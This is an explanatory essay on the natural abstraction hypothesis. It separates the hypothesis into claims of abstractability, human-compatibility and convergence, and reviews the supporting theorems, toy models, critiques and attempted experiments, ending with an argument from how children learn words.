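# The three claims of the natural abstraction hypothesis: abstractability, human-compatibility and convergence

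## What does the natural abstraction hypothesis claim?

The natural abstraction hypothesis is a conjecture about why concepts such as "tree" or "temperature" work and which minds will have them. John Wentworth, an independent researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people want), gave it its best-known form in April 2021. Roughly, he proposed that a few variables are enough to describe most physical systems for anyone at a distance from them, that ordinary human concepts are those short descriptions, and that other minds, including artificial ones, will arrive at them too. Evidence for one of these three claims need not be evidence for the others.

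### A gas in a box

A sealed litre of air at room temperature holds roughly 2.5 × 10²² molecules. Even if each molecule is treated as a tiny hard ball, a full description needs six numbers per ball, three for its position and three for its velocity, or more than 10²³ in all. For most purposes, three numbers are enough: the total energy E, the number of particles N and the volume V. The formulas for an ideal gas of such balls then give the temperature, T = 2E/(3Nk), where k is Boltzmann's constant, and the pressure, P = 2E/(3V).

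In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth (2021) uses this case to show why so few numbers can be enough. The balls bounce without friction in a closed box, so their energy, number and volume stay the same. Nothing else about the starting arrangement remains useful, because the collisions magnify every small error in what an observer knows. Someone who had measured each ball to ten decimal places could soon predict the arrangement no better than someone who knew only the energy, number and volume.

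The example supplies most of the vocabulary that the hypothesis needs. An *abstraction* is a description of a system that discards most of its detail and keeps what some range of predictions requires. *Far-away information* is what the state of a system tells you about things distant from it in space, in time or in causal steps; in the gas, the distance is time. A *summary* is a function of the system's state that keeps the far-away information. If X is the state, f(X) the summary and Y anything far from X, then

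P(Y | X) = P(Y | f(X)),

which means that once you know the summary, learning the rest of the state does not change your predictions about Y. A summary is *low-dimensional* if it needs far fewer variables than the system has. Three against 10²³ is about as favourable a ratio as anyone could ask for.

The definition allows the detail to remain useful nearby. A trillionth of a second from now, most of the molecules will not have hit anything, so their exact positions will still matter a great deal, and E, N and V would be a poor substitute. Whether something is a good summary therefore depends partly on how far away one is. The definition also allows more than one set of variables. Pressure, temperature and volume carry the same information as energy, number and volume, since either trio can be computed from the other. Two minds should therefore count as having "the same" summary if each version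 can be easily translated into the other. Otherwise, two physicists who use different notation would count as disagreeing.

A *learner* is any system that forms a model of its surroundings from data, such as a person, an animal or a trained network. According to *Maybe Insensitive Functions are a Natural Ontology Generator*, a LessWrong forum post, if hard balls are a good model of some gas, then even a superintelligence will make the same predictions about the gas as a human scientist. It will track the energy and the other conserved quantities, because it can't feasibly do better.

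All three parts of the hypothesis seem to hold for the gas. A small summary exists, physicists use it, and any other learner that has to predict the gas over long periods has little other information to use. This is probably why *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (2026), another LessWrong post, calls the gas the canonical motivating example. But the gas is a poor guide to how the parts relate in other cases, and even here the part about people needs qualification. Particle number and total energy are physicists' quantities, while the hypothesis concerns everyday concepts. The everyday word "hot" follows temperature only loosely. For example, a metal railing feels colder than a wooden one on the same winter morning, even though both are at the same temperature.

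### The 2021 statement in two points and in three

Wentworth first stated the hypothesis as two points. The first is that the physical world "abstracts well". He claims that for most systems, the information that matters far away from the system is "much lower-dimensional than the system itself", and that these low-dimensional summaries are "exactly the high-level abstract objects/concepts typically used by ...". The second is that these abstractions are natural, meaning that "a wide variety of cognitive architectures" will learn to reason with approximately the same ones.

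The first point combines a claim about physics, that small summaries exist, with a claim about psychology, that people think with those summaries. A reader could accept the first claim because of the gas example and engineering textbooks, yet doubt that "justice" or "chair" summarises far-away information in the same sense. The two-point wording gives that reader no way to accept one claim without the other. LessWrong's reference entry, *Natural Abstraction*, still uses this wording to define the hypothesis.

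Later in the same post, when he turned to testing, Wentworth separated what he had joined and arrived at three sub-claims:

- Abstractability: for most physical systems, a summary with far fewer variables than the system can hold all the far-away information.
- Human-compatibility: these summaries are the abstractions that people use "in day-to-day thought/language".
- Convergence: a wide variety of learners learn these summaries, or close approximations to them, and use them.

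Convergence, as he states it, requires learners to share the summaries from the first sub-claim, not just to resemble one another. If they shared concepts for some other reason, such as having similar eyes, that would be *mere agreement*, which is weaker.

The wording also varies in strength. The 2021 post opens by saying that the summaries are "exactly" the human concepts, which implies that every summary has a matching human concept and every such concept has a matching summary. At the end of the post, Wentworth says only that "most" high-level human concepts are natural, which allows exceptions and does not commit him to people having a concept for every summary. He again says "most human concepts" in the slides for a talk, Topos Institute's *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*. The weaker version is easier to defend, and it seems fair to treat it as his considered view. The difference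 matters because a single human concept with no matching summary would refute the opening statement but not the weaker version.

Wentworth called abstractability and human-compatibility empirical and convergence "a more mathematical claim". It is easy to write down mathematical systems that have no small summaries, so whether the systems around us have them is a fact about this universe. Which concepts people use is also a matter of fact. Convergence is closer to an if-then statement that someone might prove: if an environment has certain summaries in it, and a learner with limited computing power came out of a certain kind of training, then the learner will end up using those summaries. Wentworth hoped for such theorems, though he added that experiments would probably have to show which theorems to aim for, and that he was not yet sure what their content should be.

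Convergence is a claim about *representation*, the pattern of internal activity by which a network (or a brain) encodes what it encounters. A commenter under the post, who doubted the label, asked "Couldn't this be operationalized as empirical" if a wide variety of learners gave approximately the same predictions and the same advice on how to act. Wentworth answered no. Two systems can behave identically and have very different internal structures, and his hypothesis concerns those structures, so matching answers are not enough to establish convergence.

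It does not settle whether the claim is mathematical. Researchers can examine learners' internals as well as their behaviour, and that too is empirical work. A theorem would still leave open whether any actual brain or network meets its premises. Two years after the post, *Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023), a long review of Wentworth's programme, found no result that implied any form of convergence. For now it is safer to treat all three claims as empirical, with some hope of proving the third. Wentworth describes the hypothesis as a whole as "mainly an empirical claim".

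In the same exchange, the commenter said that human-compatibility looks like a particular type of convergence, with people as one of the learners, and Wentworth agreed. He also admitted that he could not say exactly which learners the claim covers, only that the answer has something to do with limited computation and with evolution, in a sense broad enough to include the training of neural networks. "A wide variety" therefore has no agreed boundary. This makes the claim harder to test, because one can always say that a learner that fails to converge is outside the intended class.

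### Three experiments and a thermometer

Each sub-claim came with its own proposed experiment. The test for abstractability is to run a reasonably detailed low-level simulation of something realistic and check whether the information relevant far away is low-dimensional. For the gas, this would mean simulating every ball and then finding how many numbers about the balls now are useful for predicting their state much later.

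The experiment for human-compatibility uses the same kind of simulation but tests whether the summaries correspond to anything a person would recognise, such as an object or a temperature. A simulation could pass the first test and fail this one if it yielded a handful of variables that predict everything far away but mean nothing to anybody.

To test convergence, the experimenter trains a predictor or an agent in a simulated environment whose abstractions are already known, then searches the trained system for an internal model built from those abstractions. This experiment depends on the other two because someone must first work out the environment's abstractions.

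Wentworth said at the outset that none of this was possible with the tools of 2021. Computing far-away information by brute force requires averaging over all the noisy variables between the system and whatever is far from it, and any realistic simulation has too many of them. The answer can also be too large to write down. In an example of Wentworth's that Chan, Lang and Jenner quote, a full table of how the patches of wood in one part of a chair depend on the patches in another would grow exponentially with the number of patches. There was also no efficient way to check whether a given learner had learned a given abstraction.

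He therefore planned to begin with algorithms, then repeatedly train various learners in various environments, see which abstractions they learned, build a theory that fit the results, prove what he could, and test the cases the proofs didn't cover. The holy grail of the project, as he called it, was "a thermometer for abstractions", a tool that would provably find all the learnable abstractions in an environment and present them in a standard format.

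A working thermometer would help with all three experiments. For abstractability, we could count the variables in its readings; for human-compatibility, we could compare the readings with human concepts; and for convergence, we could search trained networks for the same variables. Wentworth's "ultimate test" was to point the thermometer at the real world and see whether recognisable human concepts came out. If they did, that would be striking evidence for abstractability and human-compatibility. It would be much weaker evidence for convergence, because the thermometer is a single system built to find these summaries, and a learner trained for some other purpose might not find them.

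One reader who later reviewed the post on the forum complained that it never explained what would count as success or failure. The complaint seems fair, especially for human-compatibility, which is judged by whether people decide they recognise something. People are good at recognising things after the fact, so a stricter test would have them name the expected concepts before seeing the output. Chan, Lang and Jenner noted in March 2023 that nobody had yet run a major test, almost two years after the announcement.

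### The 2023 breakdown

Chan, Lang and Jenner discussed their reading of the programme with Wentworth in person before publishing, and then divided it up differently. They treat abstractability, the claim that our universe allows good abstractions at all, as a background assumption and number it claim 0. With a computer, for example, one can ignore the electrons and track only the voltages on its chips, or ignore the exact voltages and treat the chips as idealised logic, and still predict almost everything one cares about. All such descriptions sometimes fail, but good ones fail rarely and are far smaller than what they describe. They say that some version of this claim is uncontentious.

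They describe two hypotheses in addition to claim 0, which people sometimes conflate with each other. One, which they call the universality hypothesis, is that many cognitive systems learn similar abstractions. It has four parts.

- 1a: Most learners learn subsets of the same abstractions. One may track the speed of a gear and another its temperature, but none of them tracks the thermal jiggling of a particular atom inside it.
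- 1b: These abstractions are roughly discrete, with gaps between them.
- 1c: Most general-purpose learners are able to learn all of them. A person who has never seen snow lacks the concept, but needs only a few examples to acquire it.
- 1d: Human beings and machine-learning models both belong to the large class of learners that use these abstractions.

The other, the redundant information hypothesis, is a mathematical account of what natural abstractions are. Its core claim, 2a, is that they are functions of redundantly encoded information, which an observer could recover from many different parts of a system. For example, an observer can work out how fast a whole gear turns from any small patch of it, but can learn the velocity of a single atom only from that atom. Claim 2b gives formal definitions of redundancy, and Wentworth said he was less confident about it than about most of the rest.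 Claim 2c is that most information in our universe is not redundant, which would keep the summaries small. Claim 2d attributes this lack of redundancy to the local, noisy and chaotic way physical systems interact.

The division makes clear, as the 2021 wording does not, that convergence in Wentworth's sense combines two claims. The universality hypothesis (1a) requires only that learners use a common set of concepts, wherever those concepts come from. Claim 2a ties the shared concepts to redundant information, which is present in many places at once and therefore available far away. An experimenter who finds matching concepts in two networks has evidence for 1a but has not yet learned anything about redundancy.

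| 2021 sub-claim | Nearest 2023 claims | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Abstractability | 0, together with 2c and 2d | Claim 0 does not mention distance |
| Human-compatibility | The human half of 1d | Some natural abstractions may have no human user |
| Convergence | 1a and 1c, together with 2a | Learners may use different subsets |
| (none) | 1b | Discreteness becomes a claim of its own |

Chan, Lang and Jenner draw the links for human-compatibility and 2d, and the other links come from comparing the wording. In the abstractability row, the same word has two meanings. In the 2023 scheme, it covers any good abstraction, whatever makes it good. In Wentworth's narrower and riskier version, good abstractions are good because they hold the information that is relevant far away. An argument that "the universe obviously abstracts well" may therefore be sound for claim 0 without proving the 2021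 claim. Below, "abstractability" has Wentworth's meaning.

The claims in the other rows are weaker than the 2021 claims. In Wentworth's version of convergence, learners arrive at approximately the same summaries. Under 1a, two learners could draw on the same set of abstractions but have few in common, and 1c adds that each could learn the ones the other has. The three also note that the converse of 1d does not follow. Humans may not use every natural abstraction, and some may be too complex for a human brain to hold.

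### World, people or learners

Wentworth told Filan (2022) in *15 - Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, that abstraction is "mostly about the structure of the world". He contrasted it with modularity, the division of an organism or a network into semi-independent parts, which concerns the system's internal structure. He wanted to keep the two separate so that it would be a substantive claim that a learner's internal structure comes to reflect the abstractions outside it. If one could identify the world's abstractions only by looking at what learners use, it would be true by definition that learners use them.

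*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* draws the same distinction more sceptically. It argues that work on natural abstractions often bundles the idea that the world supports useful low-dimensional summaries with the idea that many learners converge on them. Similar learners under similar pressures might agree because of what they have in common, and their agreement would then be weak evidence about the world. This two-way split does not treat people separately from other learners, as human-compatibility does.

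Any piece of evidence can therefore be about the world, about people, or about learners in general. A simulation in which three numbers predict the far future of a gas is evidence about the world, and it would be just as good if no mind had ever existed. The speed with which a child picks up a new word from a few examples is evidence about people, though it leaves open whether the word stands for a summary of anything far away. Evidence about learners in general is the hardest to find, because most of the learners that anyone can inspect internally are networks trained on photographs that people chose to take and sentences that people wrote. When such a network has a concept of a dog much like ours, the reason may be what dogs are like or how people chose to photograph and describe them.

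## Does the world have low-dimensional summaries?

Abstractability has a weak version and a strong one. The weak version is that many systems have useful summaries far smaller than the systems themselves, although these summaries are leaky and occasionally omit a detail that matters. This is close to claim 0 of the 2023 breakdown, which is uncontentious.

The strong version is that for most physical systems, a small summary holds nearly all the information that is relevant far away. This is a much bigger claim than that useful summaries exist, because the summary has to support every prediction anyone could make from a distance, not just answer the questions somebody asks. *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* states the strong version, since it refers to "most systems" and doesn't limit what a distant observer may want to predict.

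### How detail disappears

The argument for the strong version starts from locality. Things act directly only on their neighbours, so any information that one object carries about another has to pass through whatever lies between them. *The Telephone Theorem*, a 2021 post by Wentworth, gives the example of working out how hot a toaster is from the temperature of the air some distance away. The information has to cross many layers of air molecules.

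Each layer passes on what it received, mixed with noise from small draughts and other influences that nobody is tracking. Each layer loses only a little information, but the losses add up to a severe one over thousands of layers. Predictable changes don't lose information. The air a metre away is always cooler than the toaster, but anyone who knows how much cooler can correct for the difference.

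Chaos makes detail disappear quickly, as it did in the gas. If an error in the position of a ball doubles with every collision, ten decimal places of precision last for about 33 collisions, and each further decimal place adds only three or four more. Detail can therefore disappear over a fairly short distance.

Small details can still affect distant things, even when they provide no usable information about them. The exact path of one molecule today may well change next month's weather, but nobody could use it to predict that weather, because the effect depends on countless other details that nobody could know either. *Natural Abstractions* gives the example of a mouse running from a cat. The mouse needs to know where the cat is and which way it is moving, but gains nothing from tracking single hairs, because it could never predict their effects.

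### A hundred bits on a chain

A toy example shows what this argument establishes and under what conditions. Take a row of 100 independent fair bits and pass it along a chain. At every step, the chain copies one of the bits exactly and flips each of the other 99 with probability 0.1. The far-away information at a distance of n steps is the *mutual information* between the starting row and the row n steps later, which is the number of bits by which seeing one row reduces your uncertainty about the other.

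After n steps, a noisy bit differs from its starting value with probability

pₙ = (1 − 0.8ⁿ)/2,

and it carries 1 − H(pₙ) bits of information about that value. Here H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), which is the uncertainty, in bits, about a coin that lands heads with probability p.

| Steps | Chance that a noisy bit is wrong | Information in the 99 noisy bits together | Information in the copied bit |
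|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 52.6 bits | 1 bit |
| 5 | 33.6% | 7.8 bits | 1 bit |
| 10 | 44.6% | 0.8 bits | 1 bit |
| 20 | 49.4% | under 0.01 bits | 1 bit |

A summary made up of the copied bit alone would miss 98% of the information one step away, but less than 1% twenty steps away. The one-bit summary is therefore good only at a distance, and even there it isn't perfect. At any finite distance the noisy bits still carry a trace of information, so the exact equation P(Y | X) = P(Y | f(X)) holds only for a summary that keeps all 100 bits. This is why the strong version needs the qualifier "nearly all".

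The noise would also erase nearly all the information in a much larger system. Once the noisy bits are close to random, the information in them shrinks by about 36% per step, so even 10²⁵ of them, instead of 99, would together carry less than 0.01 bits after 139 steps.

Without the flips, the chain copies all 100 bits exactly. The bits are independent, so they have no shorter description, and an observer at any distance needs all 100. This chain is just as local as the first, so locality alone does not produce small summaries. The argument also needs the noise.

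Both kinds of chain have counterparts in physics. When a commenter pointed out that starlight seems to carry information over light-years in a single hop, Wentworth replied that the light passes through many layers of nearly empty space, each of which conserves the information almost perfectly. The gas in a box would also be a noiseless chain if it consisted of perfectly elastic balls that obeyed Newton's laws exactly, because its later state would determine its earlier state. Energy, particle number and volume are a sufficient summary only because coarse measurement or quantum effects always introduce some uncertainty, which chaos magnifies.

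### The Telephone Theorem

Wentworth's Telephone Theorem generalises the first chain. It is named after the game in which players whisper a message down a line. The words are usually garbled by the end, though the message's rough length may survive. According to the theorem, information survives in the long run only if almost every step conserves it almost perfectly.

To apply this to a physical system, we draw a series of nested boundaries around it. Once you know the state of a boundary, learning about its inside must give you no further information about its outside. Statisticians call such a boundary a *Markov blanket*. Around the toaster, the boundaries could be shells of air. For the gas, they could be snapshots of all the molecules at successive moments, with time taking the place of distance. We write M₀ for the system and M₁, M₂ and so on for the boundaries. The proof sketch has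 four steps.

1. The mutual information I(M₀; Mₙ) can't rise as n grows, because no boundary can know more about the system than the boundary it heard from.
2. Mutual information is never negative. If it starts out finite, it must therefore settle towards some limit, which may be zero.
3. Close to that limit, each step loses almost nothing.
4. If a step loses nothing at all, Mₙ and Mₙ₊₁ must support the same conclusions about M₀. Let fₙ(Mₙ) stand for the probabilities that an observer would assign to the possible states of M₀ after seeing Mₙ. Then fₙ(Mₙ) = fₙ₊₁(Mₙ₊₁).

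Wentworth calls the last equation a *deterministic constraint*. It describes a quantity that an observer can compute from either of two neighbouring layers with the same result. This quantity is the copied bit in the 100-bit chain, and the energy, number of molecules and volume in the gas.

The theorem's equation only has to hold better and better as the distance grows, so a quantity can pick up some error from layer to layer, as most real ones do. Wentworth illustrates this with string. You cut two pieces to match an original piece, throw the original away, cut two new pieces to match each of those, and so on. Every cut has an independent random error with standard deviation σ. After ten rounds, a single piece is typically off by about σ√10, or more than three times σ, but the average length of all 1,024 pieces is typically within about σ of the original length. The errors of so many cuts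 mostly cancel, so the average changes less and less from one round to the next and stays about that close to the original however many rounds follow.

Temperature persists through molecular collisions in much the same way. Wentworth suspects, but has not shown, that every constraint that holds only in the limit involves an average of this sort.

Chan, Lang and Jenner gave the first full proof in 2023, and it covers this gradual case. But a commenter under *The Telephone Theorem* called the mathematics "pretty tautological". By definition, fₙ(Mₙ) is whatever Mₙ reveals about M₀. The theorem therefore means that an observer can keep that information and discard the rest, and that a finite amount of information can't keep shrinking by a noticeable amount for ever. It doesn't show how to find familiar quantities such as temperature or length.

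The same commenter noticed that the theorem describes what can be learned about a fixed starting point from ever more distant layers, whereas abstractability needs a summary, meaning a function of the starting point that predicts those layers. The commenter did not see how the theorem allows anyone to discard detail about things nearby.

These complaints are fair, but the theorem has a practical use. Instead of averaging over all the intervening variables, one can look for a quantity that has the same value when computed from either of two neighbouring layers. This requires solving equations, which is still hard but easier than the averaging.

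### What the theorem doesn't count

The four steps don't limit the size of fₙ(Mₙ), which may be a single number or as large as the whole system. The theorem also holds for the chain without flips, where the mutual information is at its limit from the start and the deterministic constraint consists of all 100 bits. A more physical example is a thousand frictionless pendulums that never touch. Each one keeps its own energy forever, so a distant observer needs at least a thousand numbers.

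Wentworth nevertheless came to think that he had more or less established abstractability. In February 2022 he described far-away information in a new way, using a procedure that repeatedly picks one part of a system and randomly resamples it given all the other parts. Anything about the original state that can still be recovered after many rounds, such as the speed of a gear, must have been present in more than one place. He argued that this surviving information includes everything that could pass through a long series of boundaries, however they are drawn. He wrote that the first part of the hypothesis was "basically proven" if his proofs held up, but noted that he had not yet dealt with the "dimension" of the summary.

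Chan, Lang and Jenner considered that exception central, because the claim is that the summaries are low-dimensional and the theorems don't establish their dimension. They agreed that our universe has good low-dimensional summaries at large distances, but they thought the evidence for this came from examples and intuition. They also reported that one of the theorems in the 2022 post had, by Wentworth's own account, a faulty proof sketch and might be false. The programme's other main theorem, which generalises a result of Koopman, Pitman and Darmois in statistics, can't show that such summaries exist, because it assumes a low-dimensional summary and derives the form that the rest of the probability distribution must then have.

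Wentworth largely conceded, replying that he had been "a bit overexcited at the time and made too strong a claim". Based on intuitions from physics, he had for a while treated deterministic constraints as practically implying low dimension, which in hindsight he found "arguably not true in general at all". He withdrew the proof but not the claim, so the strong version is again an empirical conjecture about this universe, as it was in the 2021 post.

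### Two particles, described twice

Measuring distance or redundancy requires dividing the system into parts, and the result can depend on the division. *Natural Abstractions* illustrates this with two particles on a line that are either both on the positive side or both on the negative side. Each particle's position reveals which side the other is on, so the two positions share information. But physicists often describe such a pair by its centre of mass and separation, and according to the review, these two quantities share no information.

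Suppose that both particles are near +1 or both are near −1, with equal probability, and that each position has a small, independent, bell-shaped error of the same typical size. You can then infer the sign from either position, so the two positions share about one bit. You can also infer the sign from the centre of mass, but the separation is close to zero in both cases and shares no information with the centre of mass. A definition based on information present in several places therefore gives about one bit under the first description and none under the second, even though the physical system is the same.

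Wentworth replied that the universe comes with a strongly preferred way to divide it into variables. Because physics is local, it makes sense to describe each small patch of space and time separately, but not to use variables that blend the states of distant patches. One can still describe each patch in various ways, but he thinks the choice doesn't affect which information the patches share. A physicist who joined the discussion said that the same problem arises in defining the separate branches of a quantum state, where several researchers also rely on spatial locality to pick out the right variables.

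One reviewer was not persuaded. A large collection of particles can reasonably be described by its centre of mass and each particle's distance from it, and this description combines information about distant parts. A long series of local changes of description, each overlapping the last, can also add up to one that combines information about every part.

Locality seems a good enough guide for gears and gases, where everyone agrees on what counts as near. It is less clear how locality applies to an economy or a language. The parts of an economy might be people, firms or transactions, and two firms on opposite sides of the world can be more tightly linked than two on the same street.

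### How far is far?

The Telephone Theorem describes what information survives as distance grows without limit, but everyday concepts are useful over metres and minutes. Chan, Lang and Jenner illustrate the problem with a gear. Its speed of rotation matters to someone standing a few feet away. In another galaxy, noise has wiped out information about the speed, and by the heat death of the universe the speed will certainly be irrelevant. A summary limited to what survives forever would contain almost none of the concepts that the hypothesis is supposed to explain.

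A variant of the 100-bit chain shows what a theory of finite distances would need to find. Suppose one of the 99 noisy bits is much more reliable than the rest, flipping with probability 0.001 per step. After 20 steps it still carries 0.86 bits of information about its starting value, while the other 98 together carry less than 0.01, so a good summary at that distance has two bits. After 2,000 steps the reliable bit carries less than 0.001 bits of information, and a one-bit summary is enough. Like the reliable bit, the gear's speed lasts long enough to be useful, but not forever.

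In this example the summaries come in distinct levels because one bit is a hundred times more reliable than the others. If the flip rates had been spread evenly over a wide range, the best summary would have shrunk gradually, with no natural place to stop. One open question the reviewers list is whether the world has clearly separate levels of abstraction or a continuous range of them. The theorem doesn't help answer it, since both chains have the same limit.

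Wentworth fully accepted this objection. He said that finite approximations had been a major focus of his for the previous couple of months, and that extending the results to them had been harder than he expected.

The physicist in the same discussion suggested another way to single out useful variables, which is to look for a set whose future can be predicted from its own present values. Most sets don't meet this criterion, because their future depends on a great many other variables. The density, flow and temperature of a fluid do, because they obey equations that involve only those three quantities, perhaps with some random noise added. This is why engineers can simulate a fluid without simulating its molecules. The criterion works at finite times, but it is not quite Wentworth's, since variables that meet it need not contain everything that a distant observer could learn.

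### Sleds, societies and the DNA of trees

No theorem settles whether abstractability holds, so the main argument for it is the success of science. Wentworth asks readers to imagine early scientists studying how fast a sled slides down a hill. The speed could depend on the slope, the sled's weight and material, the wetness of the snow, the phase of the moon, any blessings or curses on the sled, and billions of other things. In practice, he says, the scientists can get a consistent speed by controlling perhaps a dozen variables. He thinks the same holds in every domain of science, and that finding the right few variables is in some sense science's central task.

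This is very strong evidence for the weak version. It is much weaker evidence for the strong version, because the scientists have asked only one question about the sled. Someone watching from across the valley can also see its colour, the scratches on its side and the name painted on the front, and none of these is among the dozen variables. A commenter on Wentworth's theorem made the general point that every pixel a person sees is information from a distance, and that there is far more of this information than anyone's model of the world contains. Solid objects preserve detail especially well. A stone inscription, for example, is a chain with very few flips, and it may carry thousands of letters across many centuries.

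The examples may also be a biased sample. Physics and chemistry became the model sciences partly because their subject matter allows short descriptions, and a list of successes will include many such subjects. One reader of the 2021 post named the social sciences as a notable exception. Societies have some good summaries, such as prices and population counts, but these seldom support predictions as dependable as those about a sled.

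The three mechanisms suggest a reason. Noise erases unprotected detail, but people protect detail with writing, printing and digital error correction, which carry exact messages over long distances. A treaty clause can affect millions of people on another continent a century later, and changing one word might change what happens to them. When much of what matters far away depends on exact wording, there may be no short summary of it.

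Living things preserve detail in the same way, and Wentworth gave an example. If the earth were destroyed and only one tree remained, much of its DNA sequence would predict nothing far away, so it would not be a natural abstraction. But when there are many genetically similar trees, the sequence they share does predict things far away, because you can read it in one tree and learn about trees in the next valley. Wentworth concluded that this shared sequence could be a natural abstraction, and one too large for a human brain to hold.

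Whether the tree counts for or against abstractability depends on what "low-dimensional" means. The 2021 wording requires only that a summary be "much lower-dimensional than the system itself", and the genome meets that standard. A genome of a billion letters, at two bits per letter, comes to about 250 megabytes, while a one-tonne tree has nearly 10²⁹ atoms. But if "low-dimensional" means a handful of numbers, as with the gas, the genome does not qualify.

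Wentworth pointed out that people can refer to the shared sequence, and reason about how to measure it, without knowing its contents. He is right, and this shows how a concept could refer to a summary that nobody can hold in mind. But it also gives up the idea that people think with the summary itself. If many systems are like trees, abstractability could be true even if most of the summaries were of no direct use to a human thinker.

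### Attempts to measure summaries directly

Measuring how many variables a summary needs would be better than arguing from examples, but it would require deciding how few count as low-dimensional. One commenter proposed measuring how much information about distant parts of a system each additional variable provides. For a gas, the first three variables provide nearly all of it, and checking for air currents adds a little more. Other systems may not have such a clear cutoff. Another commenter recalled that about eight traits of plant species, such as height and seed size, can be reduced to two dimensions that capture roughly 80% of the variation, but saw no obvious reason to stop at two.

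*Computing Natural Abstractions*, which followed soon after the 2021 announcement, explains that calculating the answer directly would require working out which states of a system lead to the same predictions about distant variables, and that this is "#P-hard" in general. Problems in that class involve counting how many solutions something has, which computer scientists believe is harder than the already difficult problem of finding one. The post therefore uses an approximation in which every variable is a weighted sum of its neighbours plus noise that follows a bell curve. The calculations then require only standard matrix operations, and the approximation should be reasonable for systems that change smoothly.

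Wentworth tested this on randomly wired networks. He took two distant regions of 110 variables each and computed a matrix of covariances, which records how strongly each variable in one region varies with each variable in the other. Its *singular values* give the strengths of the separate channels connecting the regions. If only a few are large, a few numbers capture nearly all the covariance between the regions. He found between three and ten dimensions, depending on how one counts, and two of the three main ones stayed the same when he replaced one of the regions with a different one.

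The values can fall steeply. One list in the slides from Wentworth's Topos Institute talk begins with roughly 598,000, 121, 0.19 and 0.001, so the first channel is nearly 5,000 times as strong as the second.

These results support abstractability, but only in randomly wired networks of weighted sums, which are not physical systems. The approximation also leaves out chaos, one of the three mechanisms that are supposed to make the summaries small. Chan, Lang and Jenner report that the linear approach "did not pan out", as Wentworth himself had explained.

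A reader of the 2021 post ran into the problem of chaos when trying a method Wentworth had suggested. The method was to simulate some realistic objects and compute how much a small change in each starting position changes each final position. The singular values of that table of sensitivities should then be large for only a few combinations of variables, and Wentworth guessed that those combinations would correspond to recognisable objects. He warned that the method would work only if the system was not chaotic. The reader simulated hundreds of particles for more than a thousand steps, and the values exploded, even for an arrangement that looked stable. Wentworth suspected that the individual particles were moving chaotically. If so, the sensitivities were measuring influence rather than usable information, and the two differ most in the systems where the theory expects small summaries.

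By the end of 2022, Wentworth and Jeffery Andrade had each tried to compute natural abstractions in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to simple rules. Wentworth said this "basically did not work". He had more success extracting what he called local abstractions from a network that generates images. He had not written up either experiment when he reported the results, so the success is weak evidence.

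In 2023, Chan, Lang and Jenner sketched an experiment on small images of handwritten digits, each with 784 pixels. They proposed training a network to find the smallest summary of an image that leaves its pixels independent of one another, then checking whether this summary consists of the digit's identity and the handwriting style. They saw serious problems with their proposal. One was that an image of a digit does not include the writer's hand or intention, so it has no chain of causes along which to measure distance.

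One of the three people who wrote *Natural Abstractions* later stood by its criticisms and had the impression that people were discussing the subject much less than when the paper came out. Nobody seems to have published a direct measurement of this kind in 2025 or 2026, and the simulation experiment that Wentworth proposed for abstractability in 2021 still has no clear result.

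## Are human concepts those summaries?

Human-compatibility is the claim that people's everyday concepts are the same small summaries of a system that carry the information relevant far away from it. This could be false even if such summaries exist, because people might think in other terms.

It isn't obvious how human concepts could be those summaries, since the summaries of a gas are quantities, while most everyday nouns stand for kinds of thing. In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), Wentworth uses the example of a water bottle. The bottle contains an astronomical number of particles, but six numbers give its position and orientation, and the lid adds at most six more. However, those numbers summarise one particular bottle, while the word "bottle" applies to every bottle.

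Wentworth gets from the single object to the kind by way of clusters. If you measured many features of many fish, the results would bunch together. There would be an average fish and a few main ways in which fish differ from it. Let Λ stand for these statistics and x₁ to xₙ for individual fish. Then, at least roughly,

P(x₁, …, xₙ | Λ) = P(x₁ | Λ) × … × P(xₙ | Λ),

which means that once you know Λ, examining one fish teaches you nothing more about the next. Λ holds what a fish in one ocean can tell you about a fish in another. In this sense "fish" can be a summary of far-away information, where the distance is between one fish and another.

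### All, most or some

Wentworth doesn't defend the strongest of the claim's three versions, that all human concepts are summaries. He told AXRP that people use natural abstractions "for the most part" but may sometimes have missed them.

The claim that "most" human concepts fit is harder to refute, partly because nobody has said how to count them. Counting dictionary entries would give "teapot" the same weight as "water", while counting how often people use each word would favour "time" and "people" over the names of beetles. Nobody has drawn up a list under either rule, so "most" is still an impression based on examples.

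The weakest reading, that some human concepts are summaries, is nearly certain, because the speed of a gear and the position of a bottle are both examples. One reader of the 2021 post was more optimistic about alignment work that relies on some human concepts being natural than about work that needs all of them to be. But the fact that some concepts are summaries doesn't show that any given one is, so anyone who wants to rely on "tree" or "justice" has to make a separate case for it.

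Each reading has a converse, which is that people already use all, most or some of the natural abstractions. The hypothesis doesn't need the stronger converses. Suppose the world had 10,000 natural abstractions and people had 3,000 concepts, 2,900 of them natural. Then 97% of human concepts would be natural, even though people used only 29% of the natural abstractions. So finding a natural abstraction that no one has ever thought of wouldn't be evidence against human-compatibility.

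### What a child learns from one apple

Wentworth's main argument for human-compatibility is about how people learn words. In his slides for the Topos Institute, he lists "a conceptually-nice model for language foundations" among the attractions of his account. He wants to explain how a baby who sees an apple and hears "apple" once or twice soon knows what the word means.

Suppose each labelled example rules out half of a word's remaining candidate meanings. A learner who starts with 1,000 candidates then needs about 10 examples, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Now suppose the learner has no shortlist and describes each thing by 30 yes-or-no features, such as whether it is red or has legs. There are 2³⁰ possible descriptions, or about a billion. Any set of them could be the word's meaning, so there are 2 to the power of 2³⁰ candidates. Halving that number until one candidate is left takes 2³⁰ examples,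 or about a billion.

Wentworth's own version uses larger numbers. He treats an image as roughly a million bits, so a learner without a shortlist of candidate concepts would need about 2^1,000,000 labelled images to learn "apple". Babies need only one or two, so they must begin with few candidates, or at least with strong preferences among them. He thinks natural abstractions are the obvious explanation.

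Babies don't always get words right so quickly, and many call every four-legged animal a dog for a while. These errors support the idea of a shortlist about as well as the successes do, because "four-legged animal" is itself a sensible category, and no child concludes that "dog" means an arbitrary mix such as dogs and teapots.

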